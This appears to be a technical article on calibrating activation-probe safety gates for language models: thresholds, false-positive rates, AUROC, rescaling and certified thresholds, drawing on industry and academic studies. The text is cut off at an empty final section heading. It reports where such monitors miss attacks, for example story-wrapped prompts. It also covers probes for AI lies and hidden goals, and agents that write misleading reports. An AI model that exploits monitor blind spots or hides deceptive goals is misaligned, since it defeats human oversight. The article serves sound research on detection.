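# Calibration of activation-based safety detectors for language models under distribution shift

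## How an activation-based safety gate decides

An activation-based safety gate is a filter that runs alongside a large language model. While the model processes a request, the gate turns some of the numbers the model computes internally into a single score for how suspicious the request looks, and intervenes when that score passes a fixed threshold. Developers use such gates against misuse, such as requests for help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons. Calibration here mostly means choosing the threshold on a sample of data, aiming for a known error rate.

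The known rate may not hold once the gate is in use. The sample may have been too small to estimate the rate accurately. Harmless and harmful requests can get similar scores, so any threshold misclassifies some of them. The requests, or the model itself, may also change after the developer has fixed the threshold. Distribution shift is any difference between the data used for calibration and the data the gate receives in use.

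### One request, from activations to action

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a harmless request that resembles an attack, in which a user asks how the 2017 Equifax breach exploited a flaw in the Apache Struts software. The model splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through successive layers. At each layer, every token has an activation, also called a hidden state, which is a vector of typically several thousand numbers.

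The developer has to choose which layers the gate reads activations from. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind use one layer from the middle of the model. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) used cross-validation to choose layer 31 of the 80 in the open model Llama-3.3-70B. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic join the activations of all layers into one vector. They found that detection got worse as they used fewer layers.

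A probe is a small classifier that turns the activation into a score. In the simplest and commonest case it is linear:

$$z = w \cdot h + b$$

The score is $z = w \cdot h + b$, where $h$ is the activation, $w$ is a vector of learned weights, and $b$ is a learned constant. The dot product multiplies each number in $h$ by its weight and adds up the results, so $z$ measures how far the activation lies along one direction. Developers often convert $z$ to a number between 0 and 1 with the sigmoid function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which turns a score of 0 into 0.5 and a score of 3 into about 0.95. The formula doesn't guarantee that 95% of the inputs with an output of 0.95 are harmful, even though the output looks like a probability of harm. This doesn't affect the gate's verdict, because the sigmoid keeps scores in the same order, so a threshold on $z$ flags the same inputs as the matching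 threshold on $\sigma(z)$.

The probe scores each token, and a rule such as an average, a maximum or a running average combines these scores into one for the whole request. The gate then compares that score with the threshold. Kramár and colleagues score only what the user sends. Cunningham and colleagues also score the answer as the model writes it, so the gate can stop an answer partway.

Suppose that the Equifax question ends up with a combined score of 3.0 and the threshold is 2.0 (both numbers are invented). The gate now has to do something. It can refuse the request outright, or let it through and log it for later review, or escalate it to a larger and slower classifier. In the Anthropic system the larger classifier is a separate language model, fine-tuned for the task, and the final score is a weighted sum of the two:

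$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}$$

If the larger classifier gives the Equifax question −2.0, the final score is 0.75. With a refusal threshold of 2.0, the user gets an answer after a slight delay. This design refuses a request only after the larger classifier has scored it. The DeepMind team also tested a probe with two thresholds. Requests below the lower one pass, requests above the upper one count as attacks, and only those in between go to a language model. Sending about 8% of requests to the language model gave a lower error than either the probe or the language model alone, though with wide error bars.

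### How developers train a probe, and why they want one

The developer trains the probe on examples labeled harmful or harmless, running the language model over each example, storing the activations, and adjusting $w$ and $b$ to reduce the cross-entropy loss. The loss is $-\log \sigma(z)$ for a harmful example and $-\log(1-\sigma(z))$ for a harmless one, so it is large when the probe assigns high probability to the wrong label. Training does not change the language model.

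The examples can be synthetic. McKenzie and colleagues had the language model GPT-4o write theirs. Their probe targeted "high-stakes" interactions, a somewhat broader category than misuse that covers text indicating that significant harm might follow. Adding as few as 32 examples from the setting where the probe would be used then improved it significantly.

Labels cause a difficulty for any gate that works token by token, because a label usually applies to a whole exchange. Consider two exchanges with the same innocent opening, one of which later turns to nerve agents. Ordinary training would push the probe towards 0.5 throughout the shared opening, since half of the examples that start this way carry the label "harmful". Cunningham and colleagues avoid this in two steps. They first average the scores over a sliding window of 16 tokens, so that one odd token cannot condemn an exchange. They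 then weight the loss at each position $t$ by

$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar z_{t'}/\tau}}$$

where $\bar z_t$ is the averaged score and $\tau$ is a constant, which they set to 1. A position with a score of −4 then counts about a three-thousandth as much as a position with a score of 4. The probe can treat the innocent opening as innocent at almost no cost, and it pays heavily for a confident alarm anywhere in a harmless exchange. On a fixed set of about 7,000 red-team exchanges (attempts by hired testers to extract dangerous information), either step lowered the share of successful attacks, and the two together lowered it most.

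Activation probes are attractive because they add little computation. The model has to compute its activations anyway to answer, so the only extra work is the probe's own arithmetic. Cunningham and colleagues put this at about 377,000 operations per token for a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. One pass through the much smaller Gemma 3 4B, which might serve as a separate classifier, takes about 8 billion, or some 20,000 times as many. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the predecessor of the present Anthropic system, separate language models checked the traffic and added an overhead of 23.7% to running the model. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, gives an overhead of roughly 1% for the new system, including the larger classifier.

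### Counting the errors

Later sections also use the following example. A gate receives a million requests, of which 100 are harmful. It flags 1% of the harmless ones and 80% of the harmful ones.

| | Harmful | Harmless | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 9,999 | 10,079 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 989,901 | 989,921 |
| All | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless requests that the gate flags, here 9,999 out of 999,900, or 1%. The false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of harmful requests that it fails to flag, here 20%. The detection rate, which papers often call the true-positive rate (TPR) or recall, is one minus the FNR, here 80%. The operating point is the FPR and detection rate at the threshold in use. Raising the threshold lowers the FPR and raises the FNR, though either can stay the same.

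The base rate is the share of all requests that are harmful, here one in 10,000. Precision is the share of alarms that are right. It depends on the base rate $\pi$ as well as on the operating point:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi \cdot \text{TPR}}{\pi \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\cdot \text{FPR}}$$

Precision in the example is 80 out of 10,079, or 0.8%. At an FPR of 1%, the gate raises about 125 false alarms for every harmful request it catches. Lowering the FPR would raise precision far more than improving detection would. A gate that caught all 100 harmful requests at the same FPR would still be right in only 1% of its alarms. If detection stayed at 80%, an FPR of 0.1% would bring precision to 7.4%, and an FPR of 0.01% would bring it to 44%. This is why developers set FPR targets of 1% or far less for any gate that refuses requests by itself.

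Balanced test sets can hide the problem. McKenzie and colleagues, as is common, used equal numbers of high-stakes and low-stakes examples. On such a set, the gate in the example would have a precision of 98.8% with the same FPR and detection rate.

Lowering a gate's false positive rate (FPR) also lowers its detection rate. The best probe of McKenzie and colleagues caught 43% of high-stakes cases at an FPR of 1%, and they concluded that neither their probes nor most of the language models they compared could serve as standalone monitors where false alarms affect users. The same type of probe had an average AUROC above 0.95 on their development data. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random harmful input scores above a random harmless one, with ties counting half. It doesn't depend on a threshold, so a probe with a high AUROC can still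 detect poorly at the threshold a developer uses. A detection rate is also uninformative without its FPR, because any gate can reach 100% by flagging everything. The abstract of *AASE* (2026), a research framework for gates of this kind, reports a detection rate of 88%, against 50% for the safety classifier Llama Guard 3, but omits the FPR of both.

Every measured rate comes from a sample, and another sample would have given a somewhat different rate. To account for this variation, a developer can report a bound on the rate with a confidence level. The confidence level is how often the method used to calculate the bound gives a correct one. If a developer claims an FPR below 1% at a 95% confidence level, the method would give a correct bound at least 95% of the time when repeated with fresh samples. This is unrelated to how confident the probe is about a particular request.

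How much weight to give each error is a matter of judgment. Kramár and colleagues give the FPR on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of the FNR, and pick the threshold that minimises the weighted sum on validation data. Attacks are so rare in the million-request example that one percentage point of FNR is a single request, while one percentage point of FPR is 9,999 requests. At that base rate, the weighting treats one missed attack as about as bad as a thousand false alarms.

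### What developers disclose about live traffic

Google DeepMind and Anthropic state that they run probes on the traffic of their public models. Kramár and colleagues write that their findings informed the deployment of probes against cyber misuse in user-facing versions of Gemini. Their reported error rates come from test sets. The probe they selected flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts and 6.7% of harmless cybersecurity questions like the Equifax one. It missed 8.6% of short, plain attack prompts and 42% of prompts in which another model had hidden the attack inside a story.

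Through December 2025, Cunningham and colleagues ran their system on Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a shadow deployment, in which a system scores live requests without acting on the results. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, and the whole system would have refused 0.05%. If the probe had refused requests by itself at the same threshold, it would have turned away about one in 18, too many for a usable product.

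The 0.05% is a share of all queries, although Anthropic's summary calls it a refusal rate "on harmless queries", which would make it an FPR. The error matters little for false alarms, because the FPR was at most about 0.05%, and lower if some of the refused queries were harmful. The figure doesn't show the FNR on live traffic, which could only be found by checking for harmful requests among the 99.95% of queries that passed. The closest evidence on misses comes from red-teaming, where about 198,000 attempts produced one high-risk vulnerability, meaning an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

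I would also be careful with the size of the improvement.

The 87% drop in refusal rate in the summary is relative to the original system's rate of 0.38%. That figure was the increase in refusals on a sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, or about 19 additional refusals. Cunningham and colleagues also compare the new system with their own version of the earlier design, which has a refusal rate of 0.073% on production traffic, against 0.050% for the new system.

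Anthropic has since extended the design to cyber misuse. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, describes the same two stages: a probe screens all traffic, then the probe and a trained language model together decide whether to block. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, adds that most interfaces send flagged requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic expects the Fable 5.1 gate to produce significantly fewer false positives than Claude Fable 5's did at launch but to trigger more often than Opus 5's, and it accepts blocking some benign work as a safety margin. Both cards also report very low refusal rates on benign requests, 0.09% for Opus 5 and 0% for Fable 5.1 without a system prompt. Anthropic measured these rates with the probes switched off, so they cover only the models' own refusals and can't be used to estimate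 the gate's FPR.

The *Constitutional Classifiers++* figures also show distribution shift on a small scale. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of two earlier systems, both made of separate language models, to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. On Anthropic's production traffic, one refused 0.073% and the other 0.038%, both below the target. The linear probe, set to the same 0.1% on WildChat, flagged benign scientific requests at a higher rate than the separate classifiers did.

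## Ranking, probability calibration and the error rate at a threshold

A developer who calls a probe calibrated may mean that its outputs can be read as probabilities, or that its threshold gives a known false positive rate. AUROC measures only ranking, meaning how often a harmful input scores above a harmless one, but people often treat a high AUROC as evidence of both. A probe can have any one of these three properties and lack the other two.

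The table shows three hypothetical probes on a set of 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless requests. Lower values of the expected calibration error (ECE) and the Brier score, both defined below, indicate better probabilities.

| Probe | Output, harmful | Output, harmless | AUROC | ECE | Brier | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | always 0.7 | always 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.45 | 0.225 | 100% at threshold 0.5 |
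| B | always 0.5 | always 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0% or 100% |
| C | random, 0 to 1 | random, 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 1% at threshold 0.99 |

Probe A scores every harmless request at 0.6 and every harmful one at 0.7. Its ranking is perfect, but its scores are poor probabilities, because the actual rates of harm at those scores are 0% and 100%. A threshold of 0.5 would flag every request, while a threshold of 0.65 would produce no errors. Probe B scores every request at 0.5, and half of them are harmful, so it is calibrated but provides no ranking. Probe C has the 1% FPR the developer asked for, but it detects only 1% of harmful requests.

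### Measuring whether probabilities are honest

To draw a reliability curve, a developer groups test inputs by the probe's output (0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on) and plots each group's average output against the share of its inputs that are harmful. An honest probe gives a diagonal line. The ECE is the average distance from that diagonal, weighted by group size, and the Brier score is the mean squared error of the individual outputs:

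$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\lvert \bar p_b - \bar y_b \rvert \qquad\qquad \text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the output for input $i$, $y_i$ is 1 if the input is harmful and 0 otherwise, and $\bar p_b$ and $\bar y_b$ are their averages over the $n_b$ inputs in group $b$. The Brier score also depends on how well a probe separates harmful inputs from the rest, which is why probe A scores slightly better on it than the perfectly calibrated probe B. The two measures can also rank real probes differently. In a comparison in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), a small neural network applied to hidden states had the best ECE before any correction, but a linear probe had the best Brier score.

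Linear probes can rank examples fairly well and still give bad probabilities. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) trained probes on four open language models to predict whether a medical statement was correct. The average AUROC was 0.775 on statements written in the textbook style of the training data, but the average ECE across four writing styles was 0.341, which means the predicted probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by about 34 percentage points on average. In *Confidence Without Cause* (2026), the monitor with the highest AUROC, which combined hidden states with other features, also had the highest ECE.

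Scores can also have a low ECE while carrying little information about which answers are right. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) studied activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe another model's activations in words. Rescaling the oracles' confidence scores using labeled data brought the ECE close to zero, even for the scores that carried the least information about whether the oracle was right. Rescaling can do this by moving uninformative scores towards the overall share of right answers, which makes them similar to probe B's scores.

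An ECE also depends on the number of test inputs and how they are grouped. Mishra and colleagues used about 100 test statements per condition, divided into ten groups. With about ten statements in each group, even a perfectly calibrated probe would show an ECE of about 0.1 by chance. This chance error hardly affects the raw ECE of 0.341, but it makes small differences hard to interpret. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) treats ECE as secondary for related reasons and relies mainly on the Brier score and the log loss (the cross-entropy that developers use to train probes).

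### Rescaling a probe's outputs

The usual fix is to leave the probe unchanged and pass its score through a second function, which the developer fits on labeled inputs held out from training.

Temperature scaling divides the score by one number before applying the sigmoid:

$$p = \sigma(z/T)$$

The developer computes the score $z$ for each held-out input and picks the temperature $T$ that gives the lowest log loss. If the probe was overconfident, this $T$ is above 1 and moves every output towards 0.5. With $T = 2$, a score of 3 gives an output of 0.82 instead of 0.95. A score of 0 gives 0.5 at any temperature, so the method can't correct a probe whose outputs are all too high.

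Platt scaling adds a shift:

$$p = \sigma(az + b)$$

The developer fits $a$ and $b$ together, again by minimising the log loss. With $a = 0.5$ and $b = -1$, the score of 3 becomes 0.62, and an output of 0.5 corresponds to a score of 2 instead of 0. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that temperature scaling is the special case where $b = 0$.

Isotonic regression assumes only that the probability of harm doesn't fall as the score rises. The developer sorts the held-out inputs from lowest to highest score and labels the harmful ones 1 and the harmless ones 0. Wherever a value is higher than the one after it, the developer merges the two and gives both their average, and repeats this until the values never fall. Six inputs with the labels 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1 end up at 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1. A new input then gets the value for its part of the score range. The method can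 fit a curve of any rising shape, but it overfits small samples. In this example it assigns a probability of 1 based on only two inputs.

Mishra and colleagues tried Platt scaling and isotonic regression with about 100 calibration statements per condition. Platt scaling cut the average ECE from 0.341 to 0.135, while isotonic regression cut it only to 0.234, which they attribute to likely overfitting. Noise in an ECE computed from 100 test statements may make the Platt-scaled probes look worse calibrated than they are.

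### Why rescaling cannot fix a wrong ranking

If $g$ is a strictly increasing function, then a harmful input's score $s^+$ and a harmless input's score $s^-$ satisfy $g(s^+) > g(s^-)$ exactly when $s^+ > s^-$, and equal scores stay equal. AUROC depends only on the order within such pairs, so applying $g$ doesn't change it. Afrin and Shihab give this proof, which covers temperature scaling, as well as Platt scaling when $a$ is positive.

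Like the sigmoid, any strictly increasing rescaling gives every threshold on the old scores a matching one on the new scores, so the available pairs of FPR and detection rate stay the same. Suppose the harmless Equifax question scores 3.0 and a real attack scores 2.5. Any threshold low enough to catch the attack also flags the question, and no such rescaling can change that. Catching the attack without flagging the question requires a different probe or another source of information, such as the second classifier in Anthropic's system.

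Isotonic regression isn't strictly increasing, because its flat stretches give different scores the same output, which can lose information. Afrin and Shihab studied language models that grade answers and state how likely each answer is to be correct. They fitted rescalings on 24 graded answers from one kind of task and applied them to another. Isotonic regression lowered the average AUROC from 0.611 to 0.589. About a fifth of the Platt fits had a slope below 0.01, which is nearly flat.

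Rescaling a probe's scores changes which inputs get flagged if the developer leaves the threshold at the same number. Afrin and Shihab tested a rule that accepts an answer when the stated probability is at least 0.5. Platt scaling, fitted on the other tasks, lowered many probabilities below 0.5. The share of answers accepted fell from 74% to 37%, and the average cost of the decisions rose from 0.507 to 0.728. A safety gate flags high scores, so the same downward shift would make it flag fewer inputs. A developer who rescales a probe's scores therefore has to convert the threshold to the new scale or choose a new one.

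### PIDS-Bench: better probabilities and the same false alarms

In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) measured how rescaling affects detectors of prompt injection (text that tries to override a model's instructions). These detectors read the text of a request rather than another model's activations, but the argument about rescaling applies to any score. The best detector they trained themselves was DeBERTa, a small language model, fine-tuned five times with different random seeds. On ordinary test data, its AUROC was 0.998, and at a threshold of 0.5 it flagged 1.2% of the harmless prompts.

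Shire and Kim also assembled 1,472 harmless prompts that resemble attacks. They selected 872 by topic from public collections of conversations and instructions, and wrote the other 600. One prompt asks for help writing a system prompt that resists role-hijacking. At the same threshold of 0.5, the DeBERTa detector flagged 38% of these harmless prompts.

One possible explanation was overconfidence. The detector was in fact overconfident, with a best temperature of about 2, and temperature scaling more than halved its ECE:

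| | Before scaling | After scaling |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.01139 | 0.00515 |
| Brier score | 0.0116 | 0.0108 |
| FPR on hard harmless prompts | 0.3825 | 0.3825 |

Scaling could not change the FPR. Dividing a score by a positive number doesn't change its sign, so every input stays on the same side of 0.5, as Shire and Kim note. The result in the last row follows from this arithmetic, and a good detector would have shown it too.

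Their threshold sweep is better evidence that the detector itself is at fault. They tried thresholds from 0 to 1 for three kinds of detector. They wanted one that kept the F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate) at 0.95 or more on ordinary test data while flagging at most 10% of the hard prompts from public collections. No threshold did so for any detector or seed. The lowest share of those prompts that DeBERTa flagged was 22.6% on average. In one of its training runs, 32% of all the hard prompts had an output of 0.9 or more. These outputs were far above the threshold and in the same range as those for real attacks, so the prompts would still have been flagged after a small adjustment to the threshold.

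Shire and Kim chose the prompts to be difficult, so the 38% is not an estimate of the FPR in use. It does show that a low ECE guarantees little about uncommon inputs. They fitted the temperature on ordinary validation data, and because ECE is an average, it can be low on such data even when the probabilities for one uncommon kind of harmless request are badly wrong.

The thresholds in PIDS-Bench also suggest that a threshold's numerical value means little by itself. Across the five DeBERTa runs, the thresholds with the best F1 on validation data ranged from 0.01 to 0.904, although the resulting F1 scores were almost identical. Mishra and colleagues found similar variation with one of their language models, where the threshold that maximised the detection rate minus the FPR ranged from 0.04 to 1.00, depending on the style of the text.

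### Probabilities when harmful requests are rare

A detector's probabilities are calibrated only for a particular base rate of harmful requests. Developers usually train probes on roughly balanced data, but a deployed detector might receive one harmful request in 10,000.

Suppose a probe's output of 0.9 is calibrated on balanced data, so harmful requests outnumber harmless ones by nine to one among requests with this output. Because the two classes are the same size, the output is nine times as common among harmful requests as among harmless ones. This ratio carries over to live traffic if the distribution of scores within each class stays the same. The odds that a live request is harmful are 1 to 9,999 before seeing the score, so they are 9 to 9,999 after seeing it, a probability of about 0.09%.

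In general, changing the base rate from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ adds a constant to the log-odds:

$$\log\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \log\frac{p}{1-p} + \log\frac{\pi'}{1-\pi'} - \log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

Going from balanced data to traffic in which one request in 10,000 is harmful subtracts about 9.2 from the natural log-odds that a request is harmful. A detector calibrated on balanced data would have to output 0.9999 for a request to have an even chance of being harmful in that traffic.

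None of this changes the FPR or FNR, because each is a share within one class. Precision does fall as attacks become rarer. Shire and Kim calculate that the DeBERTa detector's precision would drop from 89% with nine harmless prompts per attack to 7% with 999. If a developer applied the correction but left the gate's threshold at 0.5, the gate would flag almost nothing.

Corrected probabilities are useful for weighing false positives against false negatives. Kramár and colleagues weight the FPR ten times as heavily as the FNR, so the best rule is to flag a request when its score is more than ten times as common among harmful requests as among harmless ones. With calibrated probabilities, the threshold would be 0.909 on balanced data, or about 0.1% at a base rate of one in 10,000. The example request's probabilities, 0.9 and 0.09%, are just below these thresholds. Kramár and colleagues choose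 their threshold from validation data, so they don't need calibrated probabilities.

The correction's weak point is its assumption that the examples within each class stay the same. Afrin and Shihab tested it on their language-model graders, first on data in which they had changed only the share of correct answers. Correcting for the known share lowered the average Brier score from 0.233 to 0.173, and a version that estimated the share from unlabeled scores lowered it to 0.214. They then applied the estimating version to real changes of task, such as from mathematics to summarising, which altered more than the share of correct answers. The correction made the Brier score worse in 49% of 448 cases, and worse on average.

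### The choice of harmless examples

AUROC compares harmful inputs with harmless ones, so its value depends on which harmless ones the tester picks. The overall AUROC is the average of the AUROCs for each kind of harmless input, weighted by that kind's share of the harmless examples. If 99% of the harmless examples are ordinary chat, with an AUROC of 0.999, and 1% are hard cases, with an AUROC of 0.6, the overall AUROC is 0.995, which barely reflects the poor performance on the hard cases.

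The FPR is likewise an average weighted by the mix of traffic. If 5% of a gate's harmless traffic resembled the hard prompts in PIDS-Bench and the rest resembled the benchmark's ordinary prompts, the DeBERTa detector's FPR would be about 3.1% instead of 1.2%.

Deception probes are a good example because it isn't obvious whether to compare a deceptive answer with ordinary chat or with an honest answer to the same question under the same pressure to lie. *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2025) is an early and much-cited paper on the subject, and later researchers have tested its probes against different kinds of honest answer.

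von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested eight existing probes, these among them. They had language models answer factual questions while playing characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. In the first comparison, the false answers came with an instruction to play the character, and the true answers came with the standard assistant instruction. A probe could get a perfect AUROC here just by recognising the instruction. In the second comparison, von Klinski and colleagues placed the true answers under the character's instruction as well. The false answers were the same as before, and many of the probes failed, more so than in the first comparison.

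They also built test sets in which the true answers had some other feature that probes may have learned to associate with lying. In one, the true answer put the number in round brackets when the user had asked for square ones, and the false answer followed the instruction. Each of the eight probes failed at least one of these tests. A high AUROC against default-assistant answers is therefore weak evidence that a probe detects lying.

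The same effect appears in probes that predict whether a model's answer is right. Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, sampled several answers to each question. When they compared right and wrong answers only within the same question, AUROC was 0.07 to 0.24 lower than when they pooled all questions. The probes had mostly learned which questions the model could answer. A probe trained on trivia questions kept its ranking ability on a set of mathematics problems, but its probabilities were no longer calibrated.

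More recent deception probes have done well against difficult negatives. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of a language model that both deny having a hidden goal, though one of them has it. The text is the same, so a probe has to find the difference in the activations. Their strongest type of probe reached an AUROC of 0.995. With thresholds set on data like its training data, it caught 94% of the lies at an FPR of 3%. This is much stronger evidence than a comparison with ordinary chat would be, though an FPR of 3% would still be too high for a gate that refuses requests by itself.

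Hollinsworth and colleagues count only statements that the model believes to be false, which makes labeling easier than for deception in general. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers don't yet have the confidently labeled examples of deception and honesty that they need. If some examples labeled honest are really deceptive, the measured FPR counts correct alarms on them as false.

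### What AUROC is good for

AUROC lets a researcher compare methods without first choosing a threshold for each, which matters when their scores have different units. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared probes with language models that give suspicion scores from 0 to 100, and applying the same threshold to both would have been unfair. AUROC also doesn't depend on the base rate, and it makes good use of small test sets because it uses every pair of harmful and harmless examples. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) uses AUROC to compare probes on four kinds of deception, with the caveat that deployment needs limits on the FPR.

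AUROC can mislead when evaluating a gate because it averages the detection rate equally over all FPRs from 0 to 100%. A gate that refuses requests has to operate at FPRs below 1%, which get only one hundredth of the weight. A probe that catches nothing at FPRs below 1% and everything above that has an AUROC of 0.99. Suppose another probe catches 80% of harmful inputs with no false alarms, and its detection rate rises linearly to 100% as the FPR goes to 100%. Its AUROC is 0.90, but only this second probe is worth using at a target FPR of 0.5%. AUROC also stays the same if every score rises by the same amount, even though this would raise the FPR at a fixed threshold.

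A real probe can come close to the first of these. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) trained linear probes to detect misleading reports by AI agents doing everyday tasks such as returning a purchase. One probe had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of the misleading reports when the FPR on neutral turns was 2%, but only a third as many (18.9%) when the FPR was 1%.

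## Setting the threshold from a finite sample of harmless inputs

A developer who wants a gate to flag 1% of harmless requests usually runs the probe on a sample of harmless prompts and sets the threshold at the 99th percentile of their scores. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) does this with 10,000 opening messages from WildChat, excluding duplicates and conversations flagged as toxic. A threshold set this way flags 1% of the sample by construction. Its true FPR, the share of all harmless requests from the same source that it would flag, usually differs a little from 1% and can differ a lot if the sample is small.

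With 1,000 prompts, the threshold is about the tenth-highest score, so it depends on a few unusual prompts. Another 1,000 prompts from the same source would give a different threshold. In 95% of such samples, the true FPR lies between roughly 0.5% and 1.7%. In the million-request example, a developer who planned for 10,000 false alarms could get roughly 5,000 to 17,000, even if the requests and the model don't change.

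Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, simulated 1,000 datasets of 1,000 points each, with about half the points in each dataset drawn from the class that corresponds to harmless requests. On each dataset they chose the lowest threshold that kept the measured FPR at or below 5%. Because they had specified the score distributions, they could calculate each threshold's true FPR, which was above 5% for about half of the thresholds. Five-fold cross-validation did no better.

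### A bound from the ranks of the scores

A developer can calculate how likely a threshold's true FPR is to exceed its target without knowing the score distribution. Suppose the calibration set has $m$ harmless cases, and the gate flags any score strictly above $T_r$, the $r$-th highest score among them. Let $q$ be the true FPR of this threshold.

Now let $t_\alpha$ be the score that a share $\alpha$ of all harmless requests exceed. The true FPR is above $\alpha$ exactly when $T_r$ is below $t_\alpha$, which happens when fewer than $r$ of the $m$ calibration scores are above $t_\alpha$. Each calibration score has a probability $\alpha$ of being above it. If the cases are independent, the number above it follows a binomial distribution, and

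$$P(q > \alpha) = \sum_{j=0}^{r-1} \binom{m}{j}\, \alpha^j (1-\alpha)^{m-j}$$

This sum is also the upper tail of a beta distribution, a standard distribution for quantities between 0 and 1, so

$$q \sim \text{Beta}(r,\; m-r+1)$$

The average of $q$ is $r/(m+1)$. For small target rates, the standard deviation of $q$ is about $1/\sqrt{r}$ times that average, so the relative noise depends on how many calibration prompts score near or above the threshold and very little on the sample size. If the threshold is set at the tenth-highest score, the relative noise is about 32%, whether the sample has 1,000 prompts and the target is 1% or it has 10,000 and the target is 0.1%.

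If the threshold is the tenth-highest of 1,000 scores, the formula gives a 46% chance that the true FPR is above 1%. The chance is 6.6% for the sixth-highest score and 2.9% for the fifth-highest, so a developer who wants to be 95% confident that the FPR is at most 1% has to use the fifth-highest. In general, the developer picks the largest $r$ for which $P(q > \alpha)$ is at most $\delta$, the accepted chance that the FPR exceeds the target. Tong and colleagues give this rule for any classifier that outputs scores. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) applies it to activation probes and calls the result a certified threshold.

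The extra confidence requires a stricter threshold. The table compares the usual rule with a certified threshold, for a target of 1% and a confidence level of 95%.

| Harmless cases | True FPR with the usual rule (95% of samples) | Certified threshold | Its average FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0.2% to 2.4% | highest score | 0.33% |
| 1,000 | 0.5% to 1.7% | 5th-highest | 0.50% |
| 10,000 | 0.8% to 1.2% | 84th-highest | 0.84% |

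With 1,000 harmless cases, the certified gate raises only half as many false alarms as the developer was willing to accept. The developer can bring the threshold back down at the same confidence level by collecting more harmless data.

The beta distribution is exact for continuous scores. If many inputs share a score, as when a language model rates suspicion in whole numbers from 0 to 100, the bound still holds as long as the gate flags only scores strictly above the threshold. Ties then make the gate flag fewer harmless inputs than the bound allows. If the gate also flags scores equal to the threshold, the bound can fail, because many harmless inputs may have exactly that score.

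Other bounds exist, but they can need far more data. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) derives one from a general inequality about how far a sample's distribution can be from the true one. For a threshold that flags a share $\alpha$ of the sample, it limits the true FPR to

$$\alpha + \sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2m}}$$

With 1,000 harmless inputs and $\delta = 0.05$, the square-root term is 4.3 percentage points, so a threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate has an upper limit of 5.3% on that rate. The corresponding limit from the beta distribution, with the threshold at the tenth-highest score, is about 1.6%. The general inequality covers every threshold at once and adds the same margin at each, which makes it a poor choice for rates near zero.

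### How many harmless cases a target needs

The strictest threshold a calibration set can provide is its highest score. With $r = 1$, the sum above has only one term, $(1-\alpha)^m$, which is the probability that none of the $m$ cases falls in the top share $\alpha$ of harmless scores. Requiring this probability to be at most $\delta$ gives a minimum sample size:

$$m \ge \frac{\log \delta}{\log(1-\alpha)}$$

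Certifying a threshold at 95% confidence requires at least 59 harmless cases for a target false-positive rate of 5%, 299 for 1%, and 2,995 for 0.1%. For a small target $\alpha$, the minimum is close to $3/\alpha$. With fewer cases, no threshold taken from the sample can be certified, and the only policy that meets the guarantee is to flag nothing.

A threshold certified with the minimum sample size may not be useful. Setting it at the highest of 299 harmless scores gives an average FPR of 0.33%, a third of the 1% target, and may detect very few harmful inputs. Tong and colleagues point out that more training data for the classifier can reduce the FNR but does not affect control of the FPR.

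The usual rule is noisiest at low target FPRs. If a developer sets a threshold for a 0.1% FPR using 1,000 harmless prompts, the threshold is about the highest score among them, and the true FPR lies between 0.003% and 0.37% in 95% of samples. Certifying an FPR of 0.01%, which brought precision to 44% in the million-request example, requires 29,956 harmless cases.

Large samples of live traffic are easy to collect, but some of the requests in them are harmful. Suppose a developer takes 100,000 unlabeled requests, of which ten are harmful, and sets the threshold at the tenth-highest score for a target false-positive rate of 0.01%. If eight of the ten harmful requests score above every harmless one, the threshold is the second-highest harmless score. The detector then produces fewer false alarms than planned and misses more attacks. To remove the harmful requests before setting the threshold,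 someone has to label at least the highest-scoring requests.

### Conformal risk control

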